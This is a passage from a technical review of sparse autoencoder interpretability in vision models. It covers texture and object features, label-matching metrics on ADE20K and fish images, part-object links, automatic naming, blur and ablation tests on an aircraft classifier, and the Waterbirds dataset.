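A feature that fires on the middle of a cat's flank could reasonably be labelled fur texture, animal fur or cat, and the overlay may be the same for all three. Kim and colleagues' circuit for the class "tabby" includes several of these kinds of feature. Fur texture appears in layers 1 and 2, and whiskers appear from layer 2 on. Whisker and eye features in layer 8 contribute to a cat's face feature in layer 9. The final tabby feature draws on separate layer 9 features for the cat's stripes and for animal fur. The model therefore has fur features in both early and late layers, and the later one may depend much more on the animal.

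Pictures that separate the texture from its usual object would help identify which kind a feature is:

- On a fur rug with no animal, a pure texture feature should fire, while features for animal fur and for cats should not.
- On a dog's flank, both fur features should fire, while the cat feature should stay silent.
- On a hairless cat, only the cat feature should fire.

Checking whether a feature fires on the cat's nose and eyes, which have no fur, may work as a simpler test in the first few layers. In later layers, attention can carry information about the surrounding fur into the nose patch, so a fur feature might fire there too.

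The same region can also activate features of different categories at different depths. In a photograph of a street sign, a layer-0 feature responds to the lettering as stripes, a layer-1 feature as diagonal lines and a layer-2 feature as curves. Features for letters and numbers appear from layer 3, and one for the signboard appears in layer 9. All of these can highlight the same few patches, so an overlay without a layer number is weak evidence of whether the feature represents a texture or an object.

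SAEs sometimes separate a texture from a more general pattern. In InceptionV1, Gorton examined a neuron that responded to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The SAE appeared to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. Gorton interpreted such features by sampling images from ten equal ranges of activation strength. This could reveal that a boundary detector whose strongest activations all come from images of fur also fires on the edge of a table.

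The circuits can't show where a texture ends and an object begins, because Kim and colleagues average each feature over all patches before calculating the links. But they do capture much of what drives the classification. Across 1,500 ImageNet images and a range of circuit sizes, circuits of features accounted for an average of 94.1% of the supervised model's class score, compared with 61.4% for circuits of neurons. For CLIP, the figures were 82.3% and 32.4%. Kim and colleagues also used circuits to find and remove misleading features. However, the tabby and street-sign diagrams leave out much of the computation, because they keep only three features per layer, far fewer than many of the circuits included in those averages.

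### How features change during training

These results all describe fully trained models. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed a small 12-layer vision transformer through 300 epochs (passes over ImageNet). They trained SAEs with 960 features on its CLS token at different layers and epochs. They matched features across epochs by checking whether the features ranked the same images high and low.

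A feature counted as having moved if the layer where it was most detectable shifted by more than one layer. These moves happened mostly early in training, and usually towards earlier layers. No more than about 4% of features moved deeper at any point. Where the movement was strongest, features shifted an average of about 2.5 layers earlier. The deeper layers settled sooner than the shallow ones. A feature in a finished model is therefore not always at the depth where the model first learned it.

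Features also became more specific. Järve and colleagues called a feature class-specific if its top class activated it more than twice as much as any other class did.

| Epoch | Active features examined | Class-specific | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

Most of the increase came in the first 100 epochs. This resembles the trend with depth, where general features come first and specific ones later, but it doesn't show that textures come before objects. Features that were neither class-specific nor shared by a small group of related classes all went into one remaining category, which could include colours, textures, parts and uninterpretable features. The SAEs cover only the CLS token, so there are no activation maps to help sort them.

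On ImageNet, features in the deeper layers had higher label entropy, meaning that they spread over more classes, contrary to the usual trend. On a smaller dataset that groups the photographs into a few broad classes, deeper features had lower label entropy. The authors suggest that the size of the SAE may explain the difference, since 960 features are too few for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to have its own. If so, a larger SAE trained on the same layers could make their features look considerably more specific.

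## Matching features to labelled scenes and fish anatomy

Images with labelled regions show both where a feature fired and where it should have fired but didn't, while top-activating examples show only where it fired. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs without labels, then measured how well single features matched regions that people had outlined, first in everyday scenes and then on fish.

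They used DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, as the backbone. They resized every image to give 256 patches, took the patch activations from the last layer and trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 100 million patches from ImageNet. The scenes came from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which annotators assigned pixels to 150 classes, such as sky, wall, person and lamp. They did not use these labels to train the SAEs.

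### A classifier with one feature

To compare a feature with a class, Beattie and colleagues fit a classifier whose only input is the feature's strength z at a patch:

probability that the patch belongs to the class = σ(wz + b)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and w and b are fitted to the labels. The researchers fit one classifier for every pair of feature and class, about 2.5 million for ADE20K, and keep the feature with the lowest loss for each class. A good score means that one feature tracks the class by itself. A classifier using all 16,384 features would be more accurate, but it would only show that the information is somewhere in the dictionary.

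They then report three main statistics:

- **Average precision** ranks every patch by the classifier's output. At each patch that belongs to the class, it takes the share of patches ranked so far that also belong, and then averages those shares. If a class has four patches, at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 20, the shares are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2, so the average precision is 0.70. A random ranking scores roughly the class's share of all patches.
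- **Purity** is the share of a feature's 16 strongest patches that have the same label.
- **Coverage** is the share of classes whose best feature has an average precision of at least 0.3.

The comparison methods were k-means, which sorts patches into 16,384 clusters of similar activations; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most; and semi-NMF, which builds activations from directions that can only be added, not subtracted. SAE scores differ between the paper's November 2025 version and a later revision, so the table includes both. Coverage is out of 151 classes, presumably the 150 named ones plus one for unlabelled pixels.

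| Method | Mean average precision | Coverage | Approximate number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 0.026 | 4 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 0.079 | 12 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.088 | 0.079 | 12 |
| SAE, November 2025 | 0.313 | 0.417 | 63 |
| Matryoshka SAE, November 2025 | 0.319 | 0.450 | 68 |
| SAE, revision | 0.224 | 0.264 | 40 |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK, revision | 0.389 | 0.576 | 87 |

The SAEs do better in both versions. But the plain SAE covers 63 classes in one version and 40 in the other, so an SAE's score means little without its settings. Even the best SAE leaves more than 60 classes without a good single-feature match.

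The example images follow the same pattern. The SAE's features for "person" and "toilet" fire across the whole object. PCA's "person" component misses parts of people, and the best k-means cluster for "person" fires on roads.

### Clean top patches, poor coverage

K-means scores 0.795 on purity, higher than the revised plain SAE (0.748) and PCA (0.612), but its mean average precision is only 0.031.

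Both numbers make sense given the size of the clusters. ADE20K's 2,000 validation images contain 512,000 patches, or about 31 per cluster. A class that fills 1% of the patches has 5,120 of them, so a cluster of average size could contain at most 0.6% of the class. Those 31 patches may all show the same thing, perhaps white wall in soft light, while thousands of other wall patches are in other clusters.

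An SAE feature can fail in the same way. Suppose a class makes up 1% of the dataset, and a feature fires on 100 of the class's 10,000 patches and nowhere else. The feature's purity is 1, but its average precision is about 0.02. Its top-activating examples would all belong to the class, but it would miss 99% of the class's patches.

### Matryoshka training

A large dictionary can split a general concept among many narrow features, because several specialised features may reconstruct the activations better than a general one. Matryoshka SAEs counter this by training small dictionaries nested inside the large one.

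At each training step, Beattie and colleagues draw ten random lengths between 1 and 16,384. For each length m, the SAE has to reconstruct the activation using only its first m features. The loss adds up the ten reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂₁…ₘ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Here x̂₁…ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. If m is 50, those 50 features must reconstruct patches of every kind as well as they can, which favours general patterns such as "wall" over "white wall in soft light". Later features can add the details. After training, the SAE uses all its features and works like any other SAE.

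In the November results, the Matryoshka SAE covered five more classes than the plain SAE, with almost the same mean average precision. The larger gain in the revision came from combining nesting with TopK, not from nesting alone. Mencattini and colleagues used a different training objective, which encouraged neighbouring patches to share features. This raised the F1 score of the best feature per ADE20K class from 57.5% to 65.4% of a supervised classifier's.

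In the revision, the Matryoshka SAE without TopK matched better than the plain SAE, with coverage of 0.405 against 0.264, even though it reconstructed the activations less accurately. It left 59% of the variance in the activations unexplained and used an average of 6.5 active features per patch, compared with 17% and 379 for the plain SAE.

The match also depended on the layer. In the largest DINOv3 model tested, mean average precision rose from 0.076 at layer 14 to 0.319 at layer 24, the last. This fits the earlier finding that object features appear in later layers. Layer 14 may still have clear features that this score misses, because ADE20K's classes don't include curves, fur or the left side of an object.

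The results also depended on the backbone. With the same kind of SAE, features from Perception Encoder, a Meta model trained on captioned images, reached a mean average precision of 0.110, compared with 0.389 for DINOv3. Beattie and colleagues suggest that training without captions makes activations easier to split into features. However, a comparison of two models is weak evidence for this, and Perception Encoder's developers report that its best representations aren't in its last layer.

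### Countable objects, "stuff" and parts

Computer vision researchers distinguish countable objects, such as lamps and people, from "stuff", such as sky, wall and grass. An SAE could get a respectable score on ADE20K by matching only stuff. Beattie and colleagues don't report the two groups separately, but their totals are too high for stuff alone. ADE20K has 35 classes of stuff and 115 of countable objects. The November Matryoshka SAE covered 68 classes, so even if those included the unlabelled class and all the stuff, at least 32 were countable objects. For the best SAE in the revision, the minimum is 51.

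Neither figure shows which group the SAE matches better. Mean average precision gives every class equal weight, so "wall" counts as much as "chandelier" even though it fills far more patches.

Features also get no credit for matching parts on ADE20K, because these 150 classes are almost all whole objects and surfaces. Suppose a feature fires on every car wheel and nothing else, and wheels make up 10% of car patches. Its average precision as a detector of the class "car" would be little more than 0.1, well below the 0.3 needed for coverage. A dictionary full of precise part features could therefore do badly on this test.

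### Heads, fins and eyes

FishVista labels ten categories of body part in photographs of many fish species. Beattie and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with TopK on 56,300 fish images and tested them on 4,600 others with outlined body parts.

In the November version, mean average precision was 0.610, and nine of the ten parts had a feature above the 0.3 threshold. In the revision, mean average precision was 0.543, and seven of the ten parts had such a feature. Purity fell much further, from 0.931 to 0.501. The researchers chose their SAEs by classifier loss, which doesn't directly reward clean top patches.

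The paper's examples show features for the head, dorsal fin and eye, each beside the annotators' mask. The features follow these parts closely, but they are the best match for each part, so they don't show typical performance. The paper also plots average precision for each part against the number of patches it covers. Parts that cover more patches score higher, which puts the eye, with very few patches, at a disadvantage compared with the head.

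Some of that disadvantage comes from the statistic. If heads filled 15% of patches and eyes 1%, random rankings would score about 0.15 for heads and 0.01 for eyes. Beattie and colleagues conclude that rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling or a different learning method. A comparison adjusted for chance would show more clearly how much harder these structures are to find.

A match with the head mask also doesn't prove that the feature represents heads. If most fish in the images face left, the feature could represent the left side of an object, like the feature in the supervised model.

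### The best of 16,384 features

The fish test selects at most ten features, one per body part, which is 0.06% of the dictionary. The ADE20K test selects at most 151, or 0.9%. These tests show that features for parts and objects exist, but not that most features are of this kind. The remaining 99% could represent textures, positions, backgrounds or nothing recognisable.

Choosing the best of many candidates also makes a good match more likely by luck. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using SAEs with random weights. The best matches improved as the dictionaries grew, although the SAEs had learned nothing. Luck can't explain the whole ADE20K result, because k-means also had 16,384 candidates and matched almost nothing. But scoring an untrained SAE of the same size would show how much to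 subtract for luck.

Klotz and colleagues also tested whether matched features respond when the labelled property changes. They used an image generator to edit bird photographs, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one while keeping the bird's pose and background. A feature that detects spots should activate when they are added, while one that responds to something that usually accompanies spots should not change. In other photographs, they removed one type of object, such as umbrellas.

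They scored the response as

score = (change in features matched to the added property) − (change in features matched to the removed property)

where each change is the average difference in whether at least one matched feature fires. A perfect set of features would score 2 on the bird pairs, because the first term would be 1 and the second −1. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP and bird photographs, label matching improved as the dictionary grew from 128 to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. In the larger dictionaries, features that matched the labels well were often poor detectors of the property itself. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but they used whole-image activations and at most 4,096 features, so the best size for patches could be quite different. Given their result, an edit test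 is still desirable for any match found in a dictionary of 16,384 features.

Matching each label to a single feature can also underestimate an SAE. Klotz and colleagues allowed combinations of up to three features to represent a label, and these consistently outperformed the best single feature. "Striped belly", for instance, could be split between a feature for stripes and one for the belly. A few features together may therefore represent a class well even if it fails Beattie and colleagues' coverage test.

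### Linking parts to whole objects

Part-ImageNet allows a similar test on a wider range of objects. Its annotators outlined 40 parts, such as a bird's wing or a car's side mirror, across 11 broad categories. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) used it in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* to test whether an SAE can learn which parts belong to which objects.

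Their system has two SAEs on CLIP. The local one has 8,192 features for patches, and the global one has 2,048 features for the image as a whole. A table of weights C, mostly zeros and never negative, predicts the global features from the local ones:

predicted global strengths = ReLU(C z̄ + b)

where z̄ contains each local feature's average strength over the image. A positive weight links a local feature to a global one. After training the two SAEs separately, Benou and Riklin Raviv fit C, and then alternate between adjusting the local SAE and adjusting C.

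To match a local feature to a part, they correlate the feature's strength at each patch with the part's mask, which is 1 inside the part and 0 outside, in each image containing the part. They average the correlations over these images and keep the feature with the highest average. They choose a global feature for each category similarly, using whether the category is present in the image. They then check whether C links the 11 global features to the right parts.

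The learned links had an F1 of 0.893, compared with 0.714 for links based on how often two features occur together. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed links that are correct) and recall (the share of correct links found). Of the 11 × 40 = 440 possible links, 40 are correct. The co-occurrence method had a precision of 0.833 and a recall of 0.625, which corresponds to 25 correct links out of 30 proposed. The learned links included about 36 of the 40 correct ones and about four wrong ones. On DINOv2, both F1 scores were lower (0.741 for the learned links and 0.526 for co-occurrence), but the gap between them was larger.

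Benou and Riklin Raviv use a separate locality score to measure how well the activation maps fit the masks, which the scores above don't capture. On Part-ImageNet, their features score 49.1 and PatchSAE's score 32.2. The scores are similar on COCO-Stuff, at 50.7 and 34.6, though it labels both countable objects and uncountable regions such as grass and sky.

The link test also can't detect reliance on the background, because it examines only features already matched to one of the 40 parts. A link between "bird" and a feature for branches would not count as an error. In a user study that partly addresses this, 32 participants saw heatmaps for randomly chosen links and judged whether the highlighted region was a valid part of the object. They were told to reject irrelevant background. Participants accepted the learned links more often than the co-occurrence links, but the study compared only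 ten links from each method.

### Naming a feature from its patches

Automatic naming can make a feature that correctly detects part of an object look like one that detects the whole object. CLIP-Dissect, a common naming method, matches words to whole images, as does the neuron-labelling software in the previous section. It may label a licence-plate feature "car" because the feature is active in pictures of cars.

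Benou and Riklin Raviv make the comparison patch by patch. They use CLIP-DINOiser, a modified CLIP that scores how well a word fits each location in an image. This produces a map for every candidate word, and the method chooses the word whose maps best match the feature's activation maps. If a feature fires only on licence plates, the map for "licence plate" should match it better than the map for "car", which should cover the whole vehicle.

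To test naming separately from feature quality, they treated the 40 Part-ImageNet masks as perfect features. Each method had to choose from 51 names: the 40 parts and the 11 categories.

| Method | Correct part | Named the whole object instead |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 15 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Patch-by-patch naming | 18 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The better method named only three more parts correctly. Even with perfect masks and a short list that contained the right answer, it misnamed more than half of the parts. An automatic count of "part" and "object" labels across a dictionary would therefore be unreliable, and many of the errors in this test labelled parts as whole objects.

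### Finding and describing traits of organisms

Biologists often want to know which visible traits separate similar species. Beattie and colleagues tried this with *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different species have evolved nearly identical wings. They took three pairs of lookalike subspecies and ranked features by selectivity:

selectivity = 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the probability that a random image of one subspecies activates the feature more strongly than a random image of the other. The strength for an image is the feature's highest activation over all patches. A P of 0.95 gives a selectivity of 0.9.

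A co-author who specialises in these butterflies checked the five highest-ranked features for each pair. Between three and five of them matched known distinguishing traits, including the fringe of the hindwing and the position of a red patch on the forewing. The red patch trait combines a colour, a part and a position, so it doesn't belong to a single category. One feature's top image for one species turned out to be a mislabelled specimen of the other.

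Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, went further and generated written descriptions. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on DINOv2 activations from BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect photographs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Record which features exceed a set strength in each image.
2. For each species, keep the features that make up a larger share of its activations than they do across its genus, the group of closely related species.
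3. Draw red boxes around the regions where these features fire.
4. Show a language model three boxed images of the species and ask which visible traits the boxed regions share.

This produced about 80,000 trait descriptions for 19,000 images. One SAE feature fires consistently on wings and another on antennae. On a five-point scale, descriptions based on the boxes averaged 3.91, compared with 3.15 when the language model saw three unboxed images. Three of the paper's authors gave these ratings, and they scored only 30 descriptions for each method.

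The boxes sometimes contain background, so the language model is prompted to check for this before describing anything. In one example, the selected regions in all three photographs missed the insect. The largest model tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, correctly reported no shared traits, while a smaller version described a transparent wing. GPT-5 mini described a wing, legs and a body, even though its descriptions had the highest average rating, 4.04. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a body part. Comparing a species with its genus doesn't rule out background features either, because specimens of one species might share a tray or lighting.

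Pahuja and colleagues also used the descriptions to train BioCLIP, a model that matches images of organisms with text. Its accuracy at identifying insects in field photographs rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. Training on the same images with only the species names raised it to 39.6%, so the trait descriptions added 0.3 percentage points.

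## Aircraft parts and the regions around them

A close match between a feature and a labelled body part doesn't show whether a model relies on that part, or on that feature, to classify an image. Sharma tested both on photographs of aircraft by blurring the region where a feature fires and, separately, suppressing the feature inside the model. Blurring a large enough region often changed the model's answer, but suppressing the feature never did.

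The photographs come from FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of 10,000 images. Sharma cropped each one to the box around the aircraft, then fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-Tiny model, pretrained on ImageNet, on 8,000 of the images to recognize 70 aircraft families, such as the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A330. The model classified 92.2% of the test images correctly. Sharma then froze the model and trained an SAE with 8,192 features on 392,000 patch activations from the model's final 7 × 7 grid, 49 from each training image.

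### Choosing eight features out of 8,192

Sharma selected features in four steps:

1. Run the SAE on every patch of the roughly 1,000 test images, about 49,000 patches in all.
2. For each feature, keep the 50 patches where it is strongest, along with the images they came from.
3. Rank the features by their mean strength over those 50 patches, and keep the top 100.
4. Inspect these and choose eight that show recognizable and varied patterns.

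| Main pattern in the top 50 patches | Other places where the feature fires | Most common family |
|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (pods under the wing that cover the flap mechanism) | Various parts of the fuselage | A330, 36% |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | The nose | DHC-1, 78% |
| Rear landing gear | The engine region | Boeing 737, 100% |
| Rear landing gear strut | Fuselage and areas near the engine | Dash 8, 100% |
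| Windows of business jets | Surrounding fuselage | Gulfstream, 90% |
| Struts between a biplane's wings | None listed | DH-82, 98% |
| Wing and areas near the engine | None listed | Boeing 747, 100% |
| Windows of airliners | Surrounding fuselage | Boeing 737, 78% |

The test set has about 14 images per family on average. When 50 patches all come from one family, several probably come from the same photograph, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent examples.

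The ranking in step 3 also depends on an arbitrary scale. Halving a feature's strengths and doubling its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the sparsity penalty on that feature. Many training procedures prevent this by fixing the length of every column, but Sharma mentions no such constraint. The 100 features with the highest strengths may therefore not be the 100 that contribute most to the activations.

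### Why the features look like a part plus its context

None of the eight features fires cleanly on one part in all its top patches, and Sharma treats the labels as approximate. The landing-gear feature for the 737, for example, sometimes fires on the engine, which hangs low under the wing, close to the main wheels. If a side view of an aircraft 40 metres long fills the image, each of the grid's seven columns covers nearly six metres of it. A cell that contains the wheels will also contain some of the belly and wing, and perhaps part of an engine. A feature for that combination of parts could have much the same top patches as a feature for wheels alone.

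Further evidence against a pure wheel detector is that all 50 top patches show 737s, even though every airliner has rear landing gear. The feature may represent landing gear as it looks on a 737, with the engine and fuselage around it, or it may represent the 737 as a whole and be strongest near the wheels. Patches that activate the feature moderately would help separate these readings. Finding wheels on other airliners among them would support the landing gear reading, and finding the noses and tails of 737s would support the whole-aircraft reading.

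Windows are much smaller than a cell, so a cell with windows is mostly painted metal. The SAE also has different features for business jet windows and airliner windows. These features must depend on something more specific than the presence of a window, perhaps its shape, the spacing of the row or the curve of the fuselage.

The SAE itself could create some of these mixtures. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. When an SAE had too few active features, it merged true features that tended to occur together, and it reconstructed the data better than an equally sparse SAE built from the true features. Wheels and engines occur together in many photographs of aircraft, so an SAE might merge them even if the backbone represents them separately. A good reconstruction score would not reveal the mistake.

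### Coarse cells that draw on a wide area

The coarse grid comes from the design that Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) describe in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. The network first turns each 4 × 4 square of pixels into one vector. It then halves the width and height of the grid three times, so each final cell is 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 pixels wide.

The last stage has three blocks, each with filters seven cells wide that reach three cells in every direction. The whole grid can therefore affect the middle cell after one block, but a corner cell takes two because the opposite corner is six cells away both horizontally and vertically. By the end of the stage, any pixel can in principle affect any cell.

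Pixels near a cell still influence it more than distant ones do. Heatmaps for ConvNeXt-Tiny in *Dilated convolution with learnable spacings* (2021) show the strongest influence at the centre. *FFNet* (Yun, Lee and Ro, 2024) measured the spread in ConvNeXt-Base, a larger version, using images 1,024 pixels wide. Half of the influence on the central cell came from a region covering 7.9% of the image. A square of that area would be about 288 pixels wide, which is wider than a 224-pixel image. ConvNeXt-Tiny has a third as many blocks in its longest stage, so its spread is probably narrower, but a feature probably still depends on a larger area than one bright cell in an overlay covers.

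### Blurring the region where a feature fires

For each of a feature's top 50 patches, Sharma made four copies of the source image and blurred a different region in each: the patch itself, the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, a randomly chosen patch, and the 3 × 3 block around that random patch. With eight features, this gives 400 trials for each type of region. The score in the table is the classifier's raw output for the correct family, before conversion to probabilities.

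| Blurred region | Drop in the feature's strength | Drop in the score | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top patch | 0.310 | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Random patch | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| 3 × 3 block around the top patch | 1.578 | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| 3 × 3 block around a random patch | 0.286 | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Blurring the top patch flipped six predictions, against two for the random patch, a difference that could easily be luck. The drop in score is better evidence, since it was larger for the top patch with all eight features. The difference in flips is much clearer for blocks, at 88 against 18. But a full block covers 9 of the 49 cells, or 18% of the image, so this is weak evidence about any one part. Blurring a block around a 737's wheels, for example, could hide the engines too.

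The random regions are an imperfect comparison. Even a tight crop around an aircraft has sky or runway in its corners, and a random patch can land there, so some of the difference may show only that the aircraft matters more than the sky. Blocks also shrink at the edge of the image, so a block around a random cell covers 7.4 cells on average, compared with nine away from the edge. On the other hand, if the top patch is in the middle of the grid, about one random block in six includes it, which makes the random blocks look more important than they should. A fairer comparison would blur equally large parts of the same aircraft where the feature is inactive.

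The drop in a feature's own strength under blurring gives some idea of how local the feature is. Sharma measured this drop at the top patch, whichever region was blurred. Blurring that patch alone produced 46% of the drop from blurring the whole block for the 737 landing gear, but only 8% for the windows of business jets. Landing gear is compact, whereas a row of windows continues into the next cells, so the network can still detect the windows when one cell is blurred. Blurring the eight surrounding cells and leaving the centre sharp would directly test how much the context contributes.

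Flip rates also depend on how confident the classifier was before blurring. Blurring the block reduced the predicted family's lead over the next-best family by 5.693 for the 737 landing gear and 4.795 for the warplane cockpits, but 4% of the landing-gear predictions flipped, compared with 38% of the cockpit predictions. The initial lead was probably much larger for the 737s.

### Suppressing the feature itself

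Sharma then left the images unchanged and set each feature to zero in the SAE's output, either at its top cell or at all 49 cells. The drops below are relative to the same image with the SAE's reconstruction in place and no feature set to zero, so they exclude any drop caused by imperfect reconstruction.

Suppressing a feature at the top cell alone lowered the score by an average of 0.007, while suppressing it at all 49 cells lowered the score by 0.098. Neither changed any predictions, even though these were the images where each feature fired most strongly.

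| Feature | Score drop, block blurred | Predictions flipped by the blur | Score drop, feature suppressed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings | 5.846 | 54% | 0.012 |
| Warplane cockpits | 4.765 | 38% | 0.081 |
| 737 landing gear | 4.303 | 4% | 0.073 |
| Dash 8 landing gear strut | 5.644 | 24% | 0.151 |
| Business-jet windows | 4.221 | 16% | 0.038 |
| Biplane struts | 2.691 | 6% | 0.121 |
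| 747 wing and engine area | 4.629 | 22% | 0.237 |
| Airliner windows | 3.925 | 12% | 0.074 |

The score drop from blurring a region is almost unrelated to the drop from suppressing the feature that marks it. The rank correlation across the eight features is −0.07, although eight is too few to estimate it well. Flap track fairings have the largest drop from blurring and the smallest from suppression. A region's importance is therefore not good evidence that the feature marking it is important.

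The small effect at a single cell follows from the averaging of the 49 vectors before classification. A change at one cell has 1/49 of the effect it would have if every cell changed by the same amount. For small changes, the drop in score is approximately

drop ≈ s × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₄₉) / 49

where the z's are the feature's strengths at the 49 cells, and s is how much the score rises when the feature's average strength rises by one. Suppressing only the top cell removes only the largest z. The ratio of the two drops therefore equals the total strength divided by the top strength.

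That ratio is 0.098 / 0.007 = 14. No cell can be stronger than the top one, so the features must fire on roughly 14 or more of the 49 cells in these images. Sharma doesn't report this number. It is inferred from rounded averages, so it is approximate. The same calculation gives at least 5 cells for the airliner windows, 11 for the 737 landing gear and 22 for the 747 feature. Five cells would fit a row of windows. Eleven is far more than a set of wheels would fill, which suggests that the "landing gear" feature responds to much of the 737.

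### How a region can matter when its feature barely does

Blurring a block lowered the score 46 times as much as suppressing a feature everywhere. This is possible because blurring damages everything the model detects in the region. Suppose 45 features respond to the area around an aircraft's wheels, and each adds 0.1 to the score. Blurring the area could remove all 4.5 points, while suppressing the one feature labelled "landing gear" would remove only 0.1.

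Some of the remaining features may represent almost the same thing as the suppressed one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) notes that one feature in an SAE may be split across several in another SAE trained from a different random seed. If Sharma's SAE divides landing gear among five features, suppressing one leaves four. Suppressing such features as a group, which Sharma suggests for future work, would be a fairer test of whether the classifier uses landing gear.

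The blur may also exaggerate the region's importance. It leaves a smudge unlike anything in the training photographs, which could disrupt the model's output for reasons unrelated to the missing part. Random blurring controls for some of this, but a smudge across the fuselage may be more disruptive than one in the sky.

The control for suppression is weaker. Sharma compared suppressing each chosen feature with suppressing a randomly selected one, which had almost no effect. But a random feature may well already be at zero in the image, so suppressing it would change nothing. A feature with a similar activation in the same image would be a better comparison.

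Suppressing bird features did change predictions in Stevens and colleagues' work, but those were hand-picked examples, whereas Sharma reports all 400 trials. The tasks also differ, since a blue jay without blue feathers resembles another species, while a 737 without its landing gear still has its nose, tail and engines.

### What 99.78% explained variance may conceal

Sharma's SAE explains a very high share of the variance in the test activations (99.78%). It may do so by using a great many features per patch, but the paper doesn't report how many fire. Two findings give this inference some support. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) notes that, in language models, lower reconstruction error typically comes with less sparsity. Beattie and colleagues' plain SAE, with twice as many features as Sharma's, used an average of 379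 per patch and still left 17% of the variance unexplained.

The penalty may also be weaker than it looks. Its weight of 0.01 multiplies the average strength over 8,192 features, while the error term is an average over 768 numbers. In the earlier form of the loss, which uses sums, this is equivalent to λ = 0.01 × 768 / 8,192, or about 0.0009. A feature active at strength 1 therefore lowers the loss if it reduces the summed squared error by more than about 0.0009. The paper doesn't give the scale of the activations, so it's unclear whether this penalty is weak.

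If hundreds of features fire on each patch, suppressing one would have little effect, and many features could fire over large parts of the aircraft. The estimate of 14 or more cells per image is consistent with this, though it covers only eight features, in the images where they fire most strongly.

The high score has other possible explanations. A classifier trained to separate 70 families may have unusually simple activations in its last stage, which a few features could reconstruct well. Or most of the variance may lie along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found this in several language models. One of their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. If one direction held 99% of the variance in Sharma's activations, the unexplained 0.22% could amount to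 22% of the remaining variance. Nobody has reported such a direction in ConvNeXt-Tiny, but it would be easy to check for one and to count the active features per patch.

Even a high score would not mean the features are interpretable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared standard measures of SAE quality, including reconstruction, with a test of whether a language model could predict where a feature fires from a written explanation of it. They validated the test in a user study. The standard measures did not correlate with the test results or with one another.

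### One classifier and a tight crop

The results come from one classifier, one layer and one SAE. An earlier layer of ConvNeXt-Tiny has a finer grid, which would make wheels and engines easier to separate, but its features might respond to simpler shapes rather than parts. Training for aircraft recognition may also have produced the features specific to one aircraft family. A backbone trained on general photographs is less likely to learn to distinguish a 737's landing gear from an A330's.

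Sharma chose the eight features, 0.1% of the dictionary, because they looked like aircraft structures, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the dictionary represents parts. The crop also removes most of the runway, sky and terminal buildings, and so many of the background cues a classifier could learn. Training the same classifier on the uncropped photographs would show whether it learns features for those surroundings.

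## Features for backgrounds and things that co-occur with an object

To test whether a model relies on the background, researchers need images in which the background and the object point to different answers. Sharma's crops mostly removed the background.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built such a dataset, called Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. As *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains, seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, puffins and mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training images, 95% of each type of bird appear on the matching background. In the test images, only half do. *ExMap* (2024) gives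 the counts:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a convolutional network on Waterbirds in the standard way. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on its worst group. Because a high average can hide reliance on the background, researchers who use Waterbirds also report worst-group accuracy.

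Networks sometimes favour the object over the background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) trained networks to identify the background instead of the bird, and found that they relied on the bird.

### Finding land and water features in CLIP

CLIP can classify these birds without any training on Waterbirds. It turns the image and phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird" into vectors, then picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's. If it relies on the background, it learned to do so from the captioned images it was originally trained on.

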